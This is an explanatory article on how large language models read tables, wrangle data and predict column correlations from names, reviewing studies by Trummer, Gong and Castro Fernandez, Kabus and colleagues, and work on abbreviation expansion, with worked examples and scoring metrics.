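# Can large language models predict data correlations, understand tables and wrangle data, and where do these capabilities fail?

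## How does a language model take in a table, and what is it asked to do with it?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The common chat assistants run on such models, and people increasingly use them on tabular data such as spreadsheets, database extracts and survey results. The models are asked to guess which columns are related, answer questions about a table, and get messy data ready for analysis. This last task, called data wrangling or data preparation, covers finding, cleaning, matching, filling in and reshaping data.

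The idea is only a few years old. In *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?*, Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2022) gave five wrangling tasks to GPT-3, an OpenAI model built to continue ordinary text. Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2023) recalled in *Data Wrangling with Foundation Models* that the proposal was controversial because most people in the field assumed a model first needed tuning on structured data. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?*, Trummer (2023) then tested whether a model could pick out related columns from their names alone.

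All these uses risk producing a spurious relationship, meaning one that the underlying data don't support. A model can report one because the column names make it plausible, or create one by filling in a missing value with a guess or merging two rows that should be separate.

The customer table below is invented, and small enough to check by eye.

| name | phone | city | joined | orders | spend |
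|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 312-555-0142 | Chicago | 2024-01-15 | 1 | 10 |
| Ben Cole | 617-555-0110 | Boston | 2024-02-20 | 2 | 20 |
| Carla Diaz | 312-555-0177 | | 2024-05-09 | 3 | 30 |
| Dev Shah | 617-555-0163 | Boston | 2024-03-07 | 4 | 200 |
| D. Shah | 617-555-0163 | Boston | 07032024 | 4 | 200 |

Dev Shah appears twice, Carla Diaz has no city, and the last date has no separators. The schema consists of the column names, their types and any links to other tables, and the rest of the table is cells.

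### From grid to sequence

A language model takes text, so somebody (or some software) has to write the table out as text first. This step is serialisation. In CSV, the plain format that spreadsheets export, commas separate the cells:

```
name,phone,city,joined,orders,spend
Ana Ruiz,312-555-0142,Chicago,2024-01-15,1,10
Ben Cole,617-555-0110,Boston,2024-02-20,2,20
Carla Diaz,312-555-0177,,2024-05-09,3,30
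Dev Shah,617-555-0163,Boston,2024-03-07,4,200
D. Shah,617-555-0163,Boston,07032024,4,200
```

Markdown, a light markup language common on the web, uses upright bars and a ruled line under the header:

```
| name | phone | city | joined | orders | spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 312-555-0142 | Chicago | 2024-01-15 | 1 | 10 |
| Ben Cole | 617-555-0110 | Boston | 2024-02-20 | 2 | 20 |
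| Carla Diaz | 312-555-0177 | | 2024-05-09 | 3 | 30 |
| Dev Shah | 617-555-0163 | Boston | 2024-03-07 | 4 | 200 |
| D. Shah | 617-555-0163 | Boston | 07032024 | 4 | 200 |
```

Name-value pairs repeat the column name in front of every value:

```
name: Ana Ruiz; phone: 312-555-0142; city: Chicago; joined: 2024-01-15; orders: 1; spend: 10
name: Ben Cole; phone: 617-555-0110; city: Boston; joined: 2024-02-20; orders: 2; spend: 20
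name: Carla Diaz; phone: 312-555-0177; city: ; joined: 2024-05-09; orders: 3; spend: 30
name: Dev Shah; phone: 617-555-0163; city: Boston; joined: 2024-03-07; orders: 4; spend: 200
name: D. Shah; phone: 617-555-0163; city: Boston; joined: 07032024; orders: 4; spend: 200
```

Narayan and colleagues used name-value pairs for GPT-3 and wrote a missing value as an empty string, as in Carla's row. This format keeps each label beside its value but makes the text longer. In CSV, the missing city appears only as two consecutive commas. Markdown is the most common choice, according to the survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025).

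Whatever the format, a component called a tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits, and replaces each with an integer. That list of integers is the model's entire input, as Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. There is no grid in it. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual row-by-row order in formal terms. For a table with *n* rows and *m* columns, headers *H* and cells *T*, the sequence is

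$$H_1,\ldots,H_m,\;T_{1,1},\ldots,T_{1,m},\;T_{2,1},\ldots,T_{n,m}$$

which has *m*(*n* + 1) entries. The example table gives 36, before the tokeniser splits most of them further. The cell in row *i* and column *j* lands at position *im* + *j*, so two neighbours in the same row are one step apart and two neighbours in the same column are *m* steps apart. On the page, Chicago sits directly above Boston. In the sequence there are five other cells between them, and in a table of 60 columns there would be 59.

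Models can recover much of the lost layout. Gurnee and colleagues found patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that track row and column numbers in Markdown tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a CSV table with the correct answers in one column among up to 60 others. Without tools, the model found and copied the right column almost every time. A model can therefore still read the columns of a flattened table, but the order in which the table is written out can change accuracy, as *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) showed for three small models. Some specialised research models are designed to keep the layout. *TabuLM* (2026), built for languages with little training text, attaches row and column coordinates to every token.

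Tokenisers also split numbers in odd places. One that groups digits in threes turns 07032024 into 070, 320 and 24, none of which is the day, month or year. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) linked heavy splitting to accuracy losses of up to ten points on unusual dates, in tests of GPT-4o and smaller open models such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. It also found that larger models reassemble the pieces early in their processing. A later study, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), found only a weak link between splitting and accuracy in English, German and Chinese, but a strong one in languages with less training text. In an English-language customer file, the bigger problem with 07032024 is probably that it can mean 7 March or 3 July, an ambiguity that better tokenisation can't resolve.

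### Names only, cells in the prompt, or code

What a model can get right depends first on what it receives.

At a minimum, the model receives only the schema. Trummer's models got two column names at a time. Given only the schema, a model would see just six words of the example table, so its predictions would rest on a prior, an expectation formed in training about how columns with such names usually behave. Customers who place more orders usually spend more, but the model could not check whether these five do, and it could not detect the duplicate, the gap or the broken date. The advantage of this approach is that the time needed does not grow with the number of rows. A database with 1,000 columns has 499,500 pairs of columns, so even a rough guess about which pairs to check first could save work.

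The second arrangement puts the cells in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, so the model can compare the two Shah rows or notice that one date looks unlike the rest. But prompts have a maximum length, so developers often include only a sample of a long table, as *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) describes. *CORE-T* (2026), a system that picks out the right tables for a database query, supplies the header and five randomly chosen rows. That sample shows what the values look like but is far too small for finding a duplicate elsewhere in the file. When the model states a total or a correlation without running a calculation, it predicts the figure as it would any other text, and the figure may not agree with the cells. The model also still has its prior from the column names, so a correct-looking answer about orders and spend could have come from the headings rather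 than the data.

The model can also write code, usually in Python or the database language SQL, which a computer then runs on the full table. The arithmetic is then exact, whatever the table's size, but the model learns about the data only from what the program prints. If the script reads dates as year-month-day and blanks out anything that does not fit, D. Shah's joining date disappears without an error message, and the model has no sign that anything went wrong. An agent is a language model that works this way over several steps, running code or other tools and reacting to the results. Agents usually mix the arrangements by reading the column names and printing a few rows before they write the program.

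### The wrangling tasks

Narayan and colleagues turned each task into a question with a short text answer. A prompt is zero-shot if it contains only the question and few-shot if it also includes a few worked examples.

Entity matching means deciding whether two records describe the same real thing, such as whether the rows for Dev Shah and D. Shah describe the same customer. They probably do, because they share a phone number, though two members of one household could share one too. Five rows make ten pairs to compare, but ten thousand rows make about 50 million, so working systems first use simple rules to discard the obvious non-matches, a step called blocking.

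Error detection means finding wrong entries, one value at a time. In the template from Narayan and colleagues, the question would be "Is there an error in joined: 07032024?" This template includes only one cell. If Ben Cole's city were wrongly recorded as Chicago, the model could not detect the error from that cell alone and would also need his Boston phone number. An unusual value may also be correct, such as Dev Shah's spend of 200, which is far from 10, 20 and 30.

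Imputation means filling in missing values. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, gives the example of inferring a missing city from a telephone area code. Carla's code, 312, belongs to Chicago, but people keep their numbers when they move, so "Chicago" is only a plausible guess. An analyst who fills in a thousand missing cities this way and then measures how well area codes predict cities will overestimate the link.

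Schema matching means deciding which columns of two tables hold the same kind of information. If the billing department keeps a table with the columns client, tel, town and total_paid, then name matches client, phone matches tel and city matches town. Spend probably matches total_paid, unless only one of them includes tax. Orders has no match, so the model must be able to answer "none".

Data transformation means converting values from one format to another, such as 07032024 to 2024-03-07. The eight digits don't show whether the day or the month comes first, but the matching record for Dev Shah gives the date as 7 March. A model that matches the two rows before converting the date can therefore infer the day-month order rather than guess it.

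### Three measures of correlation

Merge the two Shah rows, accept Chicago for Carla, and four customers remain, with orders of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and spend of 10, 20, 30 and 200. Correlation is how far two columns vary together. The standard measure is Pearson's *r*, which captures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

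$\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the column averages. The result ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relationship) to +1 (a perfect rising line). For orders and spend, the numerator is 290 and the denominator is 350, so *r* is 0.83. If the duplicate entry for D. Shah is missed and counted as a fifth customer, *r* rises to 0.88, making the relationship look stronger.

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, replaces each value by its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. With no ties it reduces to

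$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a row's two ranks. The customer with the most orders also spends the most, and so on down the list, so every *d* is zero and ρ is exactly 1. Spearman's measure rewards any steady rise, straight or not.

City has no numerical order, and for categories such as this Trummer used Theil's U. It gives the share of the uncertainty about one column that disappears once the other is known. Uncertainty here means entropy, *H*, counted in bits:

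$$U(X\mid Y)=\frac{H(X)-H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)},\qquad H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Two of the four customers live in Chicago and two in Boston, so city carries 1 bit. Each order count occurs only once, so knowing it fixes the city, and U(city | orders) is 1. In the other direction, orders carries 2 bits and knowing the city removes one of them, so U(orders | city) is 0.5. A column in which every value is unique gets a perfect score as a predictor of any column that varies, even though that score is no evidence about the next customer.

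Researchers turn a coefficient into a yes-or-no label by picking a cut-off. Trummer usually counted a pair as correlated when the absolute value of *r* was at least 0.9 and its p-value was at most 5%. The p-value is the probability of a coefficient at least that far from zero if the columns were unrelated. Whether a published result labels two columns as correlated therefore depends on both the measure and the cut-off. On the coefficient alone, orders and spend would fail with Pearson's *r* and pass with Spearman's ρ, though four rows are too few for a serious significance test.

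### Scoring the answers

With yes-or-no labels, every prediction is a true positive (TP: predicted yes, really yes), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN). Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of the model's yeses that are right. Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of the real yeses that the model finds. F1 combines precision *p* and recall *q* as 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*), and is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is Pearson's *r* computed between the predicted and the true labels:

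$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It runs from −1 to +1 (Trummer's paper gives 0 to 1, which is a slip), and 0 means no better than chance.

The base rate is the share of cases that are positive before anyone predicts anything. In Trummer's main test it was about 17%. Take 1,000 column pairs, of which 170 are correlated, and three ways of answering:

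| Predictor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0.83 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Finds 85 of the 170, with 85 false alarms | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A rule that never finds a correlation can have the same accuracy as a predictor that finds half of them. In Trummer's tests, the simplest baseline called two columns correlated when their names shared enough words. It reached 82% accuracy but found about 1% of the correlated pairs.

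F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on the base rate. Before Trummer trained it for the task, RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, labelled every pair as correlated. This gave an F1 of 0.29 for Pearson's *r* and 0.73 for Theil's U, where 57% of pairs counted as correlated. MCC was 0 both times. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend MCC because it is high only when a predictor does well in all four categories.

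Wrangling scores need the same care. If 10,000 customer records contain 500 duplicate pairs, a program that labels all 50 million possible pairs "different" is right 99.999% of the time but finds none of the duplicates. Narayan and colleagues scored entity matching, error detection and schema matching by F1, and used plain accuracy for imputation and transformation, where the answer is a value rather than a yes or no.

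## Can a model tell from column names alone which columns are correlated?

Database software can use rough guesses about correlation. Before it runs a query, the query optimiser estimates how many rows each step will produce and uses those estimates to choose the order of the steps. Classical optimisers treat columns as independent. Suppose that in a table of cars one row in 20 is a Toyota and one in 200 is a Corolla. A classical optimiser would multiply these fractions and estimate that one row in 4,000 is a Toyota Corolla. Every Corolla is a Toyota, so the real figure is one in 200, and an error that large can lead the optimiser to choose a slow order.

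Finding such pairs means comparing the data in two columns at a time, which takes a lot of computation in a large database. Trummer asked whether column names could show a tool which pairs to check first. The tool would still measure correlation with ordinary statistics, so a wrong guess would waste a check or miss a pair but would not by itself produce a false finding. In an earlier version of the study, *Can Deep Neural Networks Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?* (2021), Trummer conceded that correlations obvious from the names may not interest an analyst. They still matter to an optimiser that would otherwise ignore them.

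### Trummer's benchmark

Trummer downloaded 3,952 data sets from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, and measured how strongly 119,384 pairs of columns were related. About half of the pairs (59,449) were numerical. Some correlations are easy to guess from the column names. Points and Wins in a football league table correlate at 0.99, and total_bedrooms and total_rooms in a housing file correlate at 0.93. Other names give almost no clue, such as "Williamsburg Bridge" and "Unnamed: 0" in a file of bicycle counts.

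The study compared RoBERTa with two lighter models of the same kind, ALBERT and DistilBERT. Each turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, and a thin extra layer turns those numbers into a yes or a no. Trummer trained the models on 80% of the numerical pairs, about 47,000, and tested them on the rest. The name-similarity baseline needed at least half of the distinct words to appear in both names. These are the scores for Pearson's *r*, with the cut-off at 0.9:

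| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | MCC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name similarity | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| ALBERT | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| DistilBERT | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

An accuracy of 0.87 is less impressive than it looks. With a base rate of about 17%, a program that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time. Training on 47,000 examples bought roughly four points over that. (RoBERTa's blanket "yes" before training shows little about what it had picked up from ordinary text, because its yes-or-no layer had not yet learned anything.)

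The models also benefited because Trummer divided the pairs between training and test data at random, so pairs from one data set could appear in both. If a model learns in training that High and Open move together in a file of share prices, the other price columns in that file become easier to predict. When Trummer put all pairs from each data set on the same side of the split, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.60, its precision from 0.61 to 0.47 and its MCC from 0.65 to 0.53. Accuracy fell to 0.81, slightly worse than always answering "no".

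For the job Trummer had in mind, though, accuracy is the wrong measure. If 170 of 1,000 column pairs from new data sets were correlated, RoBERTa would flag about 307 pairs at the lower scores, and 145 of those would really be correlated. A tool that checked only the flagged pairs would do less than a third of the work and find 85% of the correlations, while checking 307 random pairs would find about 52. The shortlist is useful if something checks it, since more than half of the flagged pairs are false alarms. It is also worth having only where checking is slow, and Trummer's files were no larger than one megabyte each.

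The results for Theil's U are more convincing. This measure also works for text columns, so Trummer could use all 119,384 pairs. RoBERTa reached an accuracy of 0.90 and an MCC of 0.80. On data sets it had not seen, these fell to 0.82 and 0.63. The base rate is a little uncertain, since the untrained model's score implies 57% while the precision, recall and accuracy of the trained runs imply 42 to 46%. Either way, always giving the same answer would be right only 54 to 58% of the time, so the names add about 25 points of accuracy even on new data sets. Some of that gain may come from columns of unique values, which always score as perfect predictors under Theil's U and can be recognized from names such as "id" or "timestamp".

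Length mattered most among the name features that Trummer examined. RoBERTa's MCC was 0.42 for the quarter of pairs with the fewest characters and 0.83 for the longer half. Its accuracy on the longer half was 0.95, which the 2021 version reported in its abstract. The scores imply that about 16% of those pairs were correlated, so the model beat the 0.84 accuracy that always answering "no" would give. For the shortest names, its accuracy was 0.70, below the roughly 0.75 from always answering "no". However, these figures come from the random split, and a long, distinctive name may help partly because it identifies a data set that the model was trained on.

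Performance also varied with column type. RoBERTa's MCC was 0.84 for pairs of decimal columns and 0.54 for pairs of whole-number columns, a group that includes many identifiers and codes. Adding the type to each column name improved the Pearson scores by only about one point.

### From a yes or no to a range of expected values

Software can now list tens of thousands of correlations in a collection of tables, but most of the strong ones are unsurprising, like the link between daily temperature and ice cream sales. Analysts often want the correlations that a knowledgeable person would not have expected. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (Gong and Castro Fernandez, 2025) uses GPT-4o to predict what correlation to expect. The method turns the model's prior into a probability distribution over the possible values of *r*, then scores each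 measured correlation by how badly it fits that distribution.

GPT-4o needed no training on labelled pairs for this. It did receive more than the two names, since the prompt also included the name of the table, a summary of the data set and any available descriptions of the columns. It saw no cells. The procedure has four steps:

1. The prompt asks for Pearson's *r* in a fixed format, so that the program knows where in the answer the number starts.
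2. At each position in that number, GPT-4o assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The program keeps the likeliest ones. After "0." these might be 60, 70 and 30.
3. The program joins the tokens into complete numbers and multiplies their probabilities. It throws out anything that is not a number between −1 and 1, adds together different spellings of one value (0.65 and .65), and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.
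4. It places a Gaussian, or bell curve, over each value, with a height in proportion to the weight, and adds the curves up.

The third step is approximate because the probabilities come from a single generated answer. The digit probabilities depend on the sign GPT-4o wrote, so values with the opposite sign get only a rough weight.

If the values are $r_j$ and their weights $p_j$, the finished curve is

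$$f(r)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j p_j\,\varphi_\sigma(r-r_j),\qquad \varphi_\sigma(u)=\frac{e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Here $\varphi_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width σ, *r* runs from −1 to 1, and *Z* corrects for the parts of the curves outside that range. The surprise of an observed correlation is $-\ln f(r_{\text{obs}})$, which is small where $f$ is high.

Suppose that for some pair of columns GPT-4o puts a weight of 0.5 on the value 0.6, a weight of 0.3 on 0.7 and a weight of 0.2 on 0.3. With σ = 0.4, about 16% of the area lies above 1, so *Z* is 0.84. The results for two possible observations are:

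| Observed *r* | Height of the curve | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| −0.2 | 0.22 | 1.53 |
| any value, with no expectation at all | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The bottom row is a flat prior, which treats every value from −1 to 1 as equally likely. Compared with the flat prior, GPT-4o's prior makes an observed correlation of 0.8 much less surprising, even though 0.8 is higher than any value GPT-4o gave. It makes a correlation of −0.2 considerably more surprising, so that correlation would move up an analyst's list.

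These scores depend heavily on the width. Gong and Castro Fernandez chose 0.4 because it gave the lowest average surprise on 300 correlations set aside for this choice. A standard statistical rule gave a median width of only 0.08. In the example, that width would raise the surprise of −0.2 from 1.53 to 19.5, making the observation seem practically impossible.

Asking GPT-4o to estimate its uncertainty worked no better. When the prompt requested a standard deviation along with the coefficient, the model gave 0.1 in 74% of cases, including most pairs of meaningless names such as "abc123" and "xzy987". When asked what sample size it had assumed, it always answered 100. For uncorrelated variables, a coefficient calculated from 100 pairs of values has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The model's figure therefore seems to reflect sampling error in a data set of that size rather than how little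 information the model had.

### How good the predictions are

Gong and Castro Fernandez tested the method on 2,096 pairs, 2,000 from Trummer's Kaggle collection and 96 from a research collection of variables with known causes and effects. The correlations of the Kaggle pairs were spread evenly from −1 to 1, so a program that always guessed "positive" would get the sign right about half the time. The method got it right for 78.8%. Its best guess was off by 0.26 on average, about half the error under the flat prior (0.51).

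A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals from the smoothed curve did so in 89.2% of cases, against 59.9% with the narrower standard width and 49.1% with the model's own standard deviations. The 89.2% figure is reasonably close to the target, but the intervals are very wide. If GPT-4o put all its weight on zero, the interval would run from about −0.75 to 0.75. The flat prior's intervals, which cover nearly the whole range, contained 92.3% of the values. The two methods differ more clearly in average surprise, which was 0.27 with the smoothed curve and 0.69 with the flat prior.

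The method almost always predicted the sign correctly when the true correlation was above 0.7 or below −0.7, and was least reliable on sign near −0.15. Its estimates of the correlation's size were worst around −0.5. It generally guessed too close to zero when correlations were strong, whether positive or negative.

The way Gong and Castro Fernandez selected the pairs limits what these figures can show. They used GPT-4o, the model being tested, to judge whether each Kaggle column name was meaningful and dropped the pairs that failed, which removed the placeholder names that are common in real tables. They also dropped every correlation that was not statistically significant. This removed most of the pairs with no real relationship, where plausible names could lead a model to predict a spurious one. The 78.8% therefore applies only to pairs of columns that have meaningful names and are known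 to be related.

The study also converted the curve into yes-or-no predictions and compared them with RoBERTa's. GPT-4o did better at every cut-off, with an accuracy of up to 0.84 and an MCC of up to 0.53. But RoBERTa was trained on only 20% of the benchmark, about 420 pairs, whereas Trummer had trained it on 47,000. The comparison shows that GPT-4o does well without labelled examples, but not which model would do better if both had plenty of them.

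### Picking out the surprising correlations

Gong and Castro Fernandez predicted *r* to help find correlations worth studying, so they also tested whether the surprise score could find ones that experts had chosen. An earlier system, Nexus, had computed 40,538 correlations from the city of Chicago's public data, and experts had marked 15 as worth a hypothesis. Gong and Castro Fernandez mixed those 15 with 100 randomly chosen ones and ranked all 115 by surprise score.

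| Ranking | Expert picks in the top 10 | Average rank of the expert picks |
|---|---|---|
| By surprise (GPT-4o) | 8 | 21.5 |
| By RoBERTa's lowest probability of a correlation | 6 | 30.9 |
| At random | 1.3 | 58.0 |
| By strength of correlation | 0 | 95.4 |

Sorting the correlations by strength did worse than chance, because the strongest were mostly trivial, such as the same quantity recorded in different years. The surprise score ranked all four correlations about bicycle docks and neighbourhood wealth in the top six, and the link between library visits and library loans 95th.

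The test is small, and four of its 15 targets concern the same hypothesis. It is also much easier than ranking the full collection, because expert picks made up 13% of the test list but only about 0.04% of the collection. The top of a full ranking would probably contain many more correlations of no interest. Some of those could be mistakes, because the Chicago figures come from joined and averaged tables with missing values, and a bad join can produce an unexpected correlation.

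Some other evidence suggests that a model's surprise resembles a person's. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that uses a related score to steer an automatic search for hypotheses. People with graduate training in science or engineering rated 1,620 of its hypotheses, and the score matched their surprise more closely than did a model's direct ratings of how interesting or useful each hypothesis was.

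### Reasoning or recall

A model might predict a correlation well because it has read about that pair of variables. Trummer thought this unlikely for the Kaggle data, knowing of no large analysis of its correlations published before the three models were trained. The argument is weaker for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because Trummer's code had been online since 2021.

To test whether GPT-4o would change its predictions to fit a different context, Gong and Castro Fernandez took 84 pairs from the cause-and-effect collection for which the model had predicted the right sign. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short imaginary setting for each pair in which the relationship would plausibly have the opposite sign, and the two researchers checked every setting. With the setting in the prompt, GPT-4o predicted the opposite sign for 80 of the 84 pairs, or 95.2%.

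One of the four failures involved horsepower and the time a car takes to reach 100 km/h. More horsepower normally means a shorter time. In the imaginary setting, powerful engines tended to explode, so their drivers accelerated gently. GPT-4o's explanation was correct that such cars would take longer, but it still predicted a negative correlation because it treated slower acceleration as a smaller number of seconds.

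The test shows that the predictions depend on the description of the situation, not just the two column names, which is useful to an analyst who can describe an unusual data set. It is weaker evidence against memorisation, because a model could recall the familiar relationship and reverse it when the description implies the opposite. The prompt also warned that the setting might differ from Earth. A harder test would use real data that was unpublished when the model was trained, with no hint about the direction of the relationship.

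### Asking for comparisons instead of a number

The logit-based method still begins by asking for a coefficient. In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) avoided that question because the answer might repeat one memorized statement rather than draw on all of the model's training data. They were also concerned that a model that gives a sensible number might not use it when making a decision.

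The method borrows from psychology, where researchers infer what people think from simple choices. It presents the model with three invented patients, described, for example, by two lung measurements, FEV1 (how much air a person can blow out in one second) and DLCO (how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood), both on a scale where 0 is average. Patient 1 has an FEV1 of −0.5 and Patient 2 has an FEV1 of 0.5. Patient 3 has an FEV1 of 0, exactly halfway between them, and a DLCO of 1. The model must decide whether Patient 3 is more like Patient 1 or Patient 2. FEV1 alone doesn't favour either, so a model that links high DLCO with high FEV1 should lean towards Patient 2.

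By varying both of Patient 3's values over a grid, Kabus and colleagues could measure how much DLCO it takes to outweigh a given difference in FEV1. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for two-way choices:

$$P(\text{Patient 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x+\beta_2 z)}}$$

where *x* is Patient 3's value on the first measurement and *z* the value on the second. The ratio β₂/β₁ grows with the correlation, but it also depends on the scales of the measurements and on how far the model trusts each one. So the researchers swapped the two measurements, asked everything again and multiplied the two ratios. Under their assumptions the unwanted factors cancel, or nearly so, and the product is approximately the square of the correlation. With ratios of 0.9 and 0.4, for instance, the product is 0.36 and the estimate is 0.6.

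The models were gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. For FEV1 and DLCO, the larger model's implied correlation was 0.72. The smaller model's correlations followed much the same pattern but were slightly weaker.

Kabus and colleagues also asked the larger model for each coefficient directly, 50 times per pair. The answers for a pair typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. For fine-particle air pollution and total lung capacity, they formed two clusters, one positive and one negative. The estimates from comparisons had narrower margins of error than the direct answers and changed more when the prompt described a different group of patients.

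The estimates from comparisons are more precise partly because each one pools at least 1,350 answers (225 grid points, three answers each, in both directions), whereas the scatter for the direct question is between single answers. The average of 50 direct answers with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have a standard error of only about 0.03. The comparisons have a clearer advantage where the direct answers form two clusters, because the mean could fall between them at a value that the model hardly ever gives. The prompts also said that the measurements tend to be correlated, which may have pushed the model towards finding links.

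More seriously, the estimates don't always fit together. Three correlations among the same three variables limit one another. If A correlates with B at *a* and with C at *b*, the correlation between B and C cannot be lower than

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

In the lung results, DLCO correlates at 0.67 with FEV1/FVC (the share of a full breath that a person can blow out in the first second) and at 0.75 with total lung capacity. The correlation between those last two must then be at least 0.01, but the method estimates −0.55. No single group of patients could show all three correlations, though each looks plausible alone and Kabus and colleagues cite medical literature supporting the signs of two. They did not compare their estimates with patient records, and they state that the estimates describe what the model implies rather than what doctors would measure. The estimates are better treated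 as a prior to test than as a substitute for data.

### Newer models and longer descriptions

GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer models have been tested on a related but harder task. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model was given short descriptions of variables and told which variables affect which. Without any data, it had to supply the regression coefficients, meaning how much one variable changes when another rises by one unit.

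No model was best on all seven published networks in the test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shared most of the top places, but both gave different coefficients when the researchers repeated the same question, even at temperature zero. When Yamaoka and colleagues added false links to a network about household spending, the coefficients from Gemini and the two Llama models moved further from the true values, while GPT-5.4's moved closer, for no obvious reason. The researchers advise against using such coefficients in clinical decisions. A coefficient is harder to guess than a correlation because it depends on units and on the other variables in the equation, so these results don't show how well GPT-5.4 would do on Trummer's pairs.

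Survey data is an easier case because a column name can be a whole sentence. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* reports that a specially trained model, SurveyBot3000, accurately predicts correlations between survey questions from their wording, which fits Trummer's finding on long names. Survey questions also come from a narrow field in which researchers often write several versions of the same question, which should make their correlations easier to predict than those in an arbitrary table.

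Here too, models predict the signs of correlations better than their sizes. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave three models some of the answers of real people and had them fill in other questionnaires. The correlations in the simulated answers correlated with the human ones at about 0.70 to 0.73, mostly because the signs were right. The newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three measures, so an upgrade does not guarantee better predictions. People's accuracy also depends on the measure. In *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024), experts guessed the correlations between personality questions with much smaller errors than lay people did, but their guesses correlated no more strongly with the true values. This suggests that the experts mainly had a better sense of how large such correlations usually are.

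### When the names are abbreviated

Predicting correlations from column names depends on names that a model can interpret, and many databases use abbreviations like eDTPh (employee daytime phone). In *NameGuess*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured how much abbreviations hurt other table tasks. With abbreviated names, a model that translates questions into SQL produced the right query 56% of the time instead of 67%, and a program that finds related columns from the schema found 59.5% of them instead of all.

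One remedy is to have a language model expand the names first. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 9,218 column names from the public data of three American cities. GPT-4 gave exactly the expected expansion for 69.3% of them from the names alone, and for 73.4% when it also saw some of the values. People who saw ten values from each column gave the expected expansion for 43.4% of a sample of the same names. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted "picture credit" as wrong if the expected answer was "photo credit".

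Cai, Sheen and Doan (2025) found in *Columbo* that both the scoring and the data were misleading. They counted synonyms as correct and added four collections of tables from companies and environmental science, in which the tables' owners had made up their own abbreviations. The NameGuess method, now running on GPT-4o, expanded 81.5% of the names correctly on the city data but only 63 to 74% on the new collections. Cai and colleagues suspect that models were trained on more text about the subjects in public data. If so, scores on Kaggle tables, which are also public, may overstate how well a model would predict correlations in a company's private tables.

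Telling the model which table a column belonged to restored much of the lost accuracy. Given only the column name RUSS_CD, a model may expand it to "Russian Code". Given the table name RUSSELL_INDEX as well, the model can correctly expand the column name to "Russell Code", after the stock market index. A model that predicted correlations from the first reading would rely on associations with Russia, although the table is about American shares.

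Columbo, a system built by Cai and colleagues, applies the idea to a whole database. It groups related tables and writes a short summary of each one, then splits every column name into parts and expands each part using those summaries. Finally, it looks for abbreviations it has expanded in different ways, such as "dt" as both "date" and "data", and decides whether to use one expansion throughout. Columbo raised accuracy on the four new collections to between 88 and 93%. On a set of university tables, accuracy fell from 92 to 77% when the researchers removed the information about surrounding tables.

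It is less clear how much expanding abbreviated column names would help with predicting correlations. In Trummer's tests, the share of ordinary English words in the names made little difference, with an MCC of 0.60 for names with the smallest share and 0.65 for names with the largest. But RoBERTa had trained on thousands of column names from Kaggle and may have learned the common abbreviations, and that would not help it with a company's private abbreviations.

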